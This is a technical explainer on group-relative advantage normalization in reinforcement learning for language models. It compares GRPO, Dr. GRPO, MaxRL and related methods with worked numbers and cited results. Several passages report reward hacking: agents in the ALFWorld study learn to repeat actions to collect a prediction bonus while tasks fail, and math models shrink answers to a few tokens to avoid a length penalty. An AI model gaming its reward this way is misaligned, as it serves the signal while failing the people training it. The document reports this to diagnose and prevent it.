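Suppose the student samples two tokens with equal probability, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 because it puts most of its probability on a third token that the student never samples. The rewards are $-3.22$ and $-3.91$. Without a baseline, the update makes whichever token the student sampled less likely. Subtracting the average of $-3.57$ leaves $+0.35$ and $-0.35$, so the update favours the token with the higher teacher probability. If the only parameter is the student's log-odds for the first token,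 the gradient estimates change from $-1.61$ and $1.96$ to $0.17$ for both tokens, which is the true gradient.

The trainer could avoid the noise from sampling tokens altogether by computing the gradient over the whole vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens for the Qwen3 models, but this takes much more computation. Using only the student's 20 most likely tokens is cheaper. Oh and colleagues tried this shortcut in two places: in the training objective itself and in the baseline. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks:

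| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token, no baseline | 29.8 | 42.9 | 29.9 |
| Objective restricted to 20 tokens | 30.2 | 42.8 | 29.5 |
| Objective over the whole vocabulary | 33.0 | 45.1 | 31.8 |
| Sampled token, exact baseline | 33.1 | 45.4 | 32.9 |
| Sampled token, baseline from 20 tokens | 33.0 | 45.3 | 33.1 |

Restricting the objective to 20 tokens changes what the student learns, and it barely helped. Using the same 20-token approximation in the baseline worked as well as using the exact value. It also leaves the average update unchanged, because the baseline doesn't depend on which token the student sampled. The researchers estimate that a baseline that is 10% off still gives 99% of the variance reduction.

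Gradient variance was 45% to 74% lower with the baselines than without them. Oh and colleagues measured it during separate training runs, so differences between the policies may explain some of the reduction. On the 4-billion-parameter model, each step took up to 57.7% less time than with the whole-vocabulary objective.

The baseline preserves the average update, but that update is incomplete. Each token's reward counts only its own match with the teacher, even though an early token also affects the context for every later one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing term for a closely related case, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In the full gradient, each token's advantage includes the penalties on all later tokens. Adding the later terms to distillation would make the update follow the divergence over whole responses, but would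 also bring back some of the noise from later tokens.

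## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides each centred reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

Unlike subtracting the group mean, dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much each prompt counts, because $\sigma$ differs between prompts. Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), another widely used variant, keeps the division but discards every group in which $\sigma$ is zero.

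### Two groups of eight

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of eight responses is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct response gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331=2.65$, and each wrong one gets $-0.38$. If four of the eight are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$.

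A correct answer therefore counts for more when it is rare. But only one response receives the advantage of 2.65, so the group's total update is still smaller than in the evenly split group. To see this, let $k$ of the $G$ responses be correct, and let $\mu=k/G$, so that $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Write $\bar s_+$ for the mean of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ for its mean over the wrong ones. The update from the group is

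$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i s_i=\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+-\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_-=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is the direction that makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, and $\sigma$ scales the update in that direction. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the difference would be multiplied by $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$.

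| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO advantages (correct, wrong) | GRPO update size | Dr. GRPO advantages (correct, wrong) | Dr. GRPO update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.875, −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 0.500 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.109 |
| 0 or 8 | none | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A group with one correct response moves the policy 66% as far as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as far under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore raises the lopsided group's relative weight by half. It also at least doubles every update, because $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards, but a smaller step size can offset that.

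### A different objective

In a large group, $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. Dr. GRPO's average update follows $\nabla_\theta p$, so it raises the success rate as directly as possible. GRPO's average update follows $\nabla_\theta p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of another function of $p$:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

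GRPO with large groups therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Statisticians have long used the same function to give proportions a roughly constant variance.

Both objectives are highest when the success rate is 100% on every prompt. They can favor different updates when a gain on one prompt comes with a loss on another. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 50% to 60% on one prompt and lowers it from 5% to 1% on a second. The average success rate rises by 3 points, but the arcsine objective gains 0.20 on the first prompt and loses 0.25 on the second, so GRPO would avoid this update. A one-point improvement counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time as on one that it solves half the time. The same is true at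 95%, so very easy prompts get extra weight as well as very hard ones.

### What small groups do to the weights

Training groups are usually too small for this limit. The standard deviation of a few responses is too low on average, and it is often zero when success is rare. Bay and Yearick calculated how large a group must be for a prompt's average update to reach a given share of its large-group size:

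| Success rate | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 responses | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

For a prompt with success rate $p$, keeping the update within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its large-group value takes roughly $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ responses, although this estimate is too low for the hardest and easiest prompts. With eight responses, a prompt with a 50% success rate gets 93% of its large-group update, and one with a 5% success rate gets only 54%.

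The attenuation makes training fall short of the arcsine objective, but that is no drawback for a trainer who wants the highest average success rate. The attenuation mainly reduces the weights of the prompts that the division favours, which brings the weights closer together. In groups of eight, an improvement at a 5% success rate counts 1.33 times as much as one at 50%, compared with 2.3 times in the limit of large groups. The ratio stays below about 1.43 however rare success becomes.

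Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each problem over 64 attempts. They called a problem extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the extreme problems' share of the total update size from 13.9% to 24.7% and lowers the share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the extreme problems' share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%. These shares assume that $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ has the same length for every problem, which may not be true in a language model.

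The simulation ran 150 training steps on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own parameter. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. Because the prompts shared no parameters, the extra weight on hard prompts did not reduce success on the others, but it might in a language model, where prompts do share parameters.

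### Unanimous groups

If all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the policy. If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is unanimous in this way with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 59% with four responses per prompt, 44% with eight, 32% with sixteen and 17% with 64. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%, and larger groups would rarely help with these problems. The share also rises during training, as the policy learns to solve more prompts reliably.

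DAPO avoids this waste by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed zero to the update, so replacing them does not change the average update's direction. It makes each batch's update larger and less noisy, but requires generating more responses.

The outcome is different if the trainer redraws responses to the same prompt until the group contains both correct and incorrect ones. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, only about a third of groups of eight are mixed, so redrawing roughly triples the prompt's weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO, which redrew responses when a group was all correct or all incorrect, the hardest prompts improved fastest, but the method needed 3.5 times as many samples.

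Dropping the unanimous groups without replacing them takes less compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy levelled off at a higher value with these groups dropped than with them left in the batch. Dropping groups whose update is zero can make a difference because the trainer averages over the batch, and the zeros shrink that average more as the policy solves more prompts. The paper also reports a higher final accuracy from permanently removing prompts once the policy had succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts at them.

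### Are the advantages biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that ignoring unanimous groups biases the advantage estimates. For the remaining mixed groups, they compare each estimate with the true advantage, which is the reward minus the policy's actual success rate. On average, the estimates are too low for prompts with a success rate below 50% and too high for prompts above 50%.

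A prompt with a 5% success rate shows the mechanism. The average success rate over all its groups of eight is 5%, but over mixed groups it is 14.9%, because most of the groups without a correct answer have dropped out. The group mean is then too high a baseline. These are the average advantages before any division:

| Response | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
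|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.950 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Wrong | −0.050 | −0.145 | −0.044 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. The table supports a milder conclusion, because over all groups both kinds of response get exactly seven eighths of their true advantage. This is the group mean's usual factor of $(G-1)/G$, which is the same for every prompt. The excessive penalties in mixed groups make up for the missing ones in unanimous groups. They also state that the group mean is unbiased when all groups count, so their result describes the advantages in a selected set of groups and doesn't show that the average update points the wrong way. Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error in mixed groups.

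Their remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. When a group does worse than this estimate, HA-DW enlarges the advantages of its correct responses and shrinks those of its wrong ones. It does the reverse when a group does better. If the running estimate is 50% and one response in eight is correct, that response's advantage grows by about 45% and the penalties on the wrong responses shrink by about 31%, before scaling by an overall constant. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

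The gain probably comes from the new weights, not from correcting a bias. With a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 in place of the running estimate, the smaller model still scored between 47.8 and 48.1. On MATH-500, results improved by 3.4 points on the hard problems and stayed about the same on the easy and medium ones. HA-DW's results support giving hard prompts more weight more strongly than they support the claim that GRPO miscalculates those prompts' advantages.

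### The case for dividing

The main theoretical argument for the division is that prompts with sharper curvature need smaller steps. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* shows that the curvature is at most a multiple of $\sigma$ within the distance that one step covers, so GRPO's step, which is proportional to $1/\sigma$, is safe. At the current policy, the bound is a multiple of $\sigma^2$, but this doesn't justify dividing by the variance, because a step can move the policy to a point where the variance, and therefore the curvature, is higher.

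Under the paper's assumptions, this gives GRPO a better guaranteed rate of convergence whenever $\sigma$, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A prompt's $\sigma$ is 0.4 when the policy solves it 20% or 80% of the time. In the runs the researchers measured, the average ended between about 0.11 and 0.19. They also found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and a measure of curvature at the same point in training, and no correlation when the two values came from different points.

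The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct response per prompt, and that an update for one prompt doesn't affect any other. Early in training, the last assumption was nearly true of the 1.5-billion-parameter model studied, but the prompts' gradients became increasingly entangled later. The argument for dividing is therefore strongest when prompts don't interfere with each other. In that case, the policy can also master all of them, so the objection that dividing changes how GRPO trades one prompt against another doesn't matter.

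The same paper proposes a way to keep the adaptive steps without changing the objective. Its variant, IS-GRPO, samples each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation:

$$\sum_x \frac{\sigma_x}{\sum_{x'}\sigma_{x'}}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta p_x}{\sigma_x}=\frac{1}{\sum_{x'}\sigma_{x'}}\sum_x\nabla_\theta p_x$$

The two factors of $\sigma_x$ cancel, so the average update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. In practice the trainer has to estimate $\sigma_x$ from past groups, which makes the cancellation approximate.

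### The case for leaving it out

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that dividing by the standard deviation creates a "question-level difficulty bias" by giving extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. This weight is a distortion if the goal is the highest average success rate. The extra weight on easy prompts is hard to defend for any goal, because a model that already solves a problem 95% of the time has little left to learn from it.

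A developer may want the extra weight on very hard prompts, since the model cannot yet solve them, but checker errors also do the most damage there. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the responses marked correct are wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives extra weight to a group whose only response marked correct may be wrong.

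Bay and Yearick treat the decision whether to divide by the standard deviation as a choice of goal, with Dr. GRPO for raising the average success rate and GRPO for putting more weight on hard prompts. Experiments can still test whether the choice makes much difference in practice.

### Head-to-head tests

Most comparisons include a third method, which subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All prompts in a batch share one divisor, so their relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO.

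*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports the clearest advantage for GRPO's division. It compared the three methods on Qwen2.5-Math models with groups of eight, using three training runs for each result here:

| Model and test problems | Group's standard deviation | Batch's standard deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easy school mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5B, hard school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
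| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 7B, MATH levels 1–5 (training problems) | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

The small model did better on all three tests when dividing by the group's standard deviation, even though the researchers had tuned the step size for the method without division. The methods performed about equally for the first 100 steps. The gap on the hard problems then grew to about 7 points before narrowing to 3. With the larger model, the differences between the three methods were within the variation between runs. That model already solved 68% of the training problems at the start, so few prompts produced mixed groups, and those that did were similar in difficulty. IS-GRPO scored 87.1 in this setting, probably because it stopped sampling solved problems. In another run of the 7B model, on harder problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation finished about 6 points ahead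 of not dividing on a competition benchmark, but that was a single run on a small test.

Khatri and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt, and all three methods performed similarly. They chose the batch's standard deviation because it did marginally better, and longer runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours supported the choice. Their estimate of final accuracy has an error margin of about 0.02, so they could have missed a difference of one or two points. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, also found no significant difference between the three methods in test performance or the growth of response length.

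In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues found that when they subtracted the group mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave higher accuracy than dividing by the group's, for both sizes of Qwen3 base model. They also tested removing the division. On easy problems, the policy soon answered almost everything the same way, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it inflated the updates. Removing the division there made training more stable and more accurate. It made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied. Both the mean and the standard deviation came from the batch in this second test, so it doesn't compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO, though readers sometimes take it as a verdict on GRPO.

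Two studies directly conflict: group division came first in one and lost to batch division in the other. Both studies trained models on school mathematics problems, among others, but they used different models and different tests. Liu and colleagues tested on six mathematics benchmarks that include competition problems, whereas the small-model results above come from problems much closer to the training data. Extra weight on the easiest and hardest problems could help a model solve more problems like those it trained on without helping it elsewhere, but neither study tested this.

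The null results are easier to explain. In a mixed group of eight, $1/\sigma$ lies between 2.0 and 3.0, so division can change the relative weight of two groups by at most a factor of 1.5. With 16 responses, the limit is a factor of about 2.1. AdamW, the usual optimizer, largely cancels any factor that all updates share, which removes most of the remaining difference between dividing by the batch's standard deviation and not dividing. A moderate change in weights should matter most when many unsolved prompts differ widely in difficulty, and hardly at all when most prompts are solved or similar in difficulty.

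### Dividing by the number of successes

If extra weight on hard prompts is useful, a trainer can add it without also favouring easy ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of 7 and each wrong one gets $-1$. With four correct, the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, as in GRPO. With seven correct, they are $+0.14$ and $-1$. The same steps as before give an update of $(1-\mu)(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, which shrinks steadily as the success rate rises.

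The method follows from maximizing $\log p$, the logarithm of the success rate, in place of $p$. This is how developers train a model when they have the right answers to copy. The gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ is correct}\big]$$

The trainer can estimate it by averaging the gradients of the correct responses, whereas REINFORCE divides their sum by the number of all responses. Subtracting the average gradient of the whole group, a control variate with a mean of zero, reduces the noise and gives the advantages above.

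A finite group cannot follow $\log p$ exactly, because it gives no update when it contains no correct response. The paper proves that the simple estimator instead follows the first $G$ terms of a series for the logarithm:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the ordinary success rate, and each further term puts more weight on rare successes. The version with the control variate optimizes the first $G-1$ terms, because it skips groups without a success. Sampling more responses therefore reduces noise and also brings MaxRL's objective closer to $\log p$.

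The weights that follow from these formulas, relative to a prompt that the policy solves half the time, are:

| Method | 1% success rate | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| MaxRL, groups of 8 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MaxRL, very large groups | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

MaxRL changes the weights far more than GRPO does at the same group size, and its measured effects are larger. On a maze task with a million different training mazes, MaxRL with 4 responses per prompt did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. When a 360-million-parameter model trained for 50 passes over the same school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes, while MaxRL improved more slowly at first, overtook them at about 30 and ended higher.

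MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger gain was in the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct, which GRPO training often lowers. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, the MaxRL models matched the GRPO models with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts.

These results weaken the conclusion that difficulty weighting hardly matters. GRPO's version may just be too mild at common group sizes, with half of the extra weight going to easy prompts instead of hard ones. However, MaxRL is more vulnerable to faulty checkers, because a prompt whose rare "successes" are all checker errors gets one of the highest weights.

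### Graded rewards and groups of two

The identity, the arcsine objective and MaxRL's main results concern right-or-wrong rewards. With graded rewards, the standard deviation no longer depends only on the average, so a prompt's difficulty doesn't determine its weight. Suppose two prompts have an average reward of 0.5. On the first, the policy scores 0 or 1 equally often, and on the second it scores 0.4 or 0.6 equally often. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, so in large groups GRPO gives the same improvement in reward five times as much weight on the second prompt. This ratio has no upper limit, and when rewards are nearly equal, dividing by the standard deviation makes very small differences count as much as large ones.

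Discarding groups also becomes riskier. If a trainer drops every group whose rewards differ by less than some threshold, the lost updates are small but not zero. Yang and colleagues show that the error in the remaining advantages can persist when rewards are graded. In that case, the discarded groups no longer cancel it.

With large groups, dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change the direction of each prompt's own update, because $\sigma$ is nearly the same for every group sampled from that prompt. In small groups, $\sigma$ depends on which responses were sampled, so dividing by it can change which response the policy learns to prefer.

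The extreme case is a group of two. Each reward lies half their difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half their difference, so the advantages are always $+1$ and $-1$ unless the rewards are equal. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same effect as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. Because the advantages depend only on which reward is higher, the policy learns to maximize its chance of outscoring another of its own responses instead of its average reward.

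These goals can conflict. Suppose a cautious style of answer always scores 0.5, while a bold style scores 0.6 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The bold style averages 0.36, but it scores higher in 60% of comparisons with the cautious one. For a policy that uses both styles equally often, and whose only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the bold style, the average update is $-0.0175$ without division, towards the cautious style, and $+0.05$ with division, towards the bold one.

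By contrast, the division is harmless for right-or-wrong rewards in groups of two. Every mixed pair has a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO's step is twice Dr. GRPO's on every prompt. Groups of three also give a constant ratio, though a different one, because the standard deviation is the same whether one or two responses are correct.

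## Groups in which the rewards are nearly equal

Two groups of four responses show how much dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between graded rewards:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.707 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| 0.501, 0.500, 0.500, 0.499 | 0.000707 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.001, 0, 0, −0.001 |

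Making all the reward gaps in a group a thousand times smaller barely changes how strongly GRPO updates the policy, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Right-or-wrong rewards, scored 1 or 0, don't have this problem, because a group of eight with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.33.

### Small differences and scoring noise

A reward gap of 0.001 could reflect a real difference in quality or just noise in the scoring, and the advantages are the same either way. Differences in noise between prompts therefore matter a great deal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio within a group, but it gives a group that is mostly noise as much influence as one that is mostly signal.

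Suppose the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in two groups, while the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. Noise makes up 2% of the two groups' combined squared advantages if the advantages aren't divided by each group's standard deviation, and 50% if they are. The share rises because noise accounts for 99% of the reward variance in the second group, which after division counts as much as the first.

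The same paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reward model's scores with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general user requests, from 57.0% to 61.2%, but made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without division, but that paper multiplied the undivided advantages by 6, so part of the gain may come from a different step size.

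If the rewards are pure noise, their effect on a plain policy gradient update averages to zero, even after division by the group's standard deviation. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change a response's probability, can make that average nonzero. In *Spurious Rewards*, GRPO training with randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper's explanation is that clipping strengthens behaviours that were already likely. Those behaviours happened to be useful here, but amplified noise could just as easily reinforce unhelpful ones.

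### The small constant in the denominator

Most GRPO code divides by $\sigma+\varepsilon$ instead of $\sigma$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the total size of the resulting advantages:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i^2=\frac{G\,\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\varepsilon)^2}$$

The constant therefore multiplies every advantage by $\sigma/(\sigma+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, if rounding errors make equal rewards differ by about $10^{-8}$, their advantages shrink to 1% of what they would otherwise be. But the advantages in the 0.501 group shrink by only 0.1%. The constant helps only when the unwanted spread is about the size of the constant or smaller.

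In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films in response to Reddit requests. One reward they considered for each title was the share of people in the thread who had suggested it. Suppose that, at a given rank, one list in a group of eight has a title that one of 40 people suggested, and the other seven lists have titles nobody suggested. The first title's reward is 0.025 and the others' rewards are zero. With the paper's constant of $10^{-4}$, the first title's advantage is 2.61. If all 40 people had suggested it, its advantage would be 2.65.

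They describe this fortyfold amplification as a worst case. One of their runs with fractional rewards and group division diverged, but another, which used a different model and controlled list length, trained normally.

### Agents rewarded for accurate predictions

Small differences in reward do more damage when the policy can exploit them. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task and received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Because success was rare, Wang added a small bonus for predicting the next observation, such as the agent's location or whether a container would be open.

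A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the bonus for a step was $\lambda$ times the change in this score since the previous step, with $\lambda=0.1$. Over an attempt, these changes add up to the last score minus the first. The bonus could therefore change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, which is 1% of the reward of 10 for success.

It isn't negligible when every attempt in the group fails. Let $s_i$ be the prediction term before multiplication by $\lambda$, with mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ in the group. Since all attempts get the same task reward, the advantage is

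$$\hat A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s+\varepsilon}\approx\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so making the bonus ten times smaller barely changes the update unless $\lambda\sigma_s$ becomes as small as $\varepsilon$, which was $10^{-6}$, or another reward term causes most of the spread in rewards. Wang's agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, so the cancellation holds closely only when that penalty varies much less than the bonus.

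Wang tested the prediction with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and the agents ended with success rates of 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%.

All eleven runs that kept the bonus and the ordinary group division collapsed. Nine were in ALFWorld, with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and groups of 4, 8 and 16. The other two were in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The 4-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld reached 34% success after 25 training steps, then declined and stayed at zero from step 85.

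The collapsed agents had learned to make accurate predictions easily by repeating the same actions. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. It also made fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent. As it failed more often, more groups contained no success, so the bonus had more influence on training.

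Wang then changed one ingredient at a time. These are the average success rates over the last six checks during training for the 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Training in ALFWorld | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| The same, without division | 51.6% |
| No bonus and no division | 52.6% |
| GRPO with the bonus, dropping groups that all failed | 39.6% |
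| GRPO with a random bonus of the same variance | 23.4% |

Removing only the division brought the success rate back to the baseline, but the agent still did about as well without the bonus. The run with the random bonus shows that amplified noise can be harmful even when the policy cannot exploit it, although that run's success rate never fell permanently to zero. The division has to be removed early. When Wang removed it 70 training steps after an agent's success rate had first reached zero, the rate did not recover during the next 50 steps.

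Wang also devised an early-warning rule that raises an alarm once the policy's choices have become less varied, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and applied the rule to fourteen others. It caught all three collapses among the fourteen, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised an alarm on one of the eleven runs that had looked healthy. That agent later scored below the baseline on a longer test, so this alarm may also have been justified. Three collapses are too few to estimate how reliable the rule is, and its thresholds are specific to this kind of agent and bonus.

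The evidence for the collapse is stronger, but it comes from one author, one model family with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly one run per setting. The software also made the amplification unusually severe because it treated each step as a separate sample and pooled up to 200 steps from the four attempts before computing the standard deviation. One value among $n$ can lie at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is about 1.7 for four values and 14 for 200. Advantages of 7 to 9 would have been impossible if the software had used one total reward per attempt.

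This kind of collapse can also happen without pooling steps, when each response gets a single reward. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, giving 1 for a correct answer and subtracting a length penalty of up to 0.3. When every response to a question was wrong, the shortest had the highest reward. Accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs, and the final responses were only a few tokens long. Penalties of up to 0.1 and 0.5 also led to collapse.

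Without the division, a single run kept an accuracy of 71.8%. In Yu's example of a group with only wrong answers, removing the division reduces the largest advantages from about 1.4 to 0.12, while advantages in groups with both right and wrong answers stay around 0.7. The length penalty still applies, but the reward for correct answers outweighs it.

### Lucky guesses

GRPO gives a rare correct answer a large advantage whether the model worked it out or guessed it. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lone correct response among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 in either case.

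They split the success rate $p$ into two parts:

$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the probability of getting it right otherwise. On a question with four options, random guessing gives $p_g=0.25$. If the model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time, its success rate is 32.5%, and fewer than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning.

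Guessing matters less when the answer is open-ended. In a set of about 7,400 mathematics problems, 56% were classed as having answers from a limited range. But random guesses are right only 4.8% of the time in the largest such category, whole numbers from −10 to 10, and 1% of the time or less in most of the others. Guesses can still account for most of the correct answers to a hard problem, and they account for more than 80% when $p_r=0.01$ and $p_g=0.048$.

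A model can learn to reason more often even when some of its lucky guesses are reinforced. Suppose half of the responses to a four-option question are guesses, and the other half use reasoning and are correct 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.425, so guesses score 0.175 below it on average and reasoned answers score 0.175 above it. About a quarter of the guesses are correct and get positive advantages, but the rest get negative ones, and the average update favours reasoning. In this case, lucky guesses mainly add noise. They become a bias when guessing succeeds at least as often as the model's attempts at reasoning.

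The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response an advantage of 1 and every wrong response $-n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses in the group. A lone correct response among 16 gets 1 instead of 3.87. In the notation of the previous section, the group's update becomes

$$\frac{n^+}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

so its size rises with the success rate, whereas MaxRL's falls. SignBalance reduces the influence of rare successes whether or not they are lucky, and it gives a lone wrong answer among 16 an advantage of −15.

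With a half-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 34.2%. SignBalance scored higher on AQuA, a multiple-choice test (35.4% against 29.5%), but lower on MATH-500, where answers are open-ended (53.6% against 56.6%). With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8% and GRPO 42.8%.

These results are weak evidence that amplified guesses were the cause. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't amplify rare successes in this way, also averaged 34.2% with the smaller model, while DAPO, which does, reached 36.3%. Wang and colleagues selected the best checkpoint from each run and did not measure how often the trained models guessed.

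### Rare responses that exploit the grader

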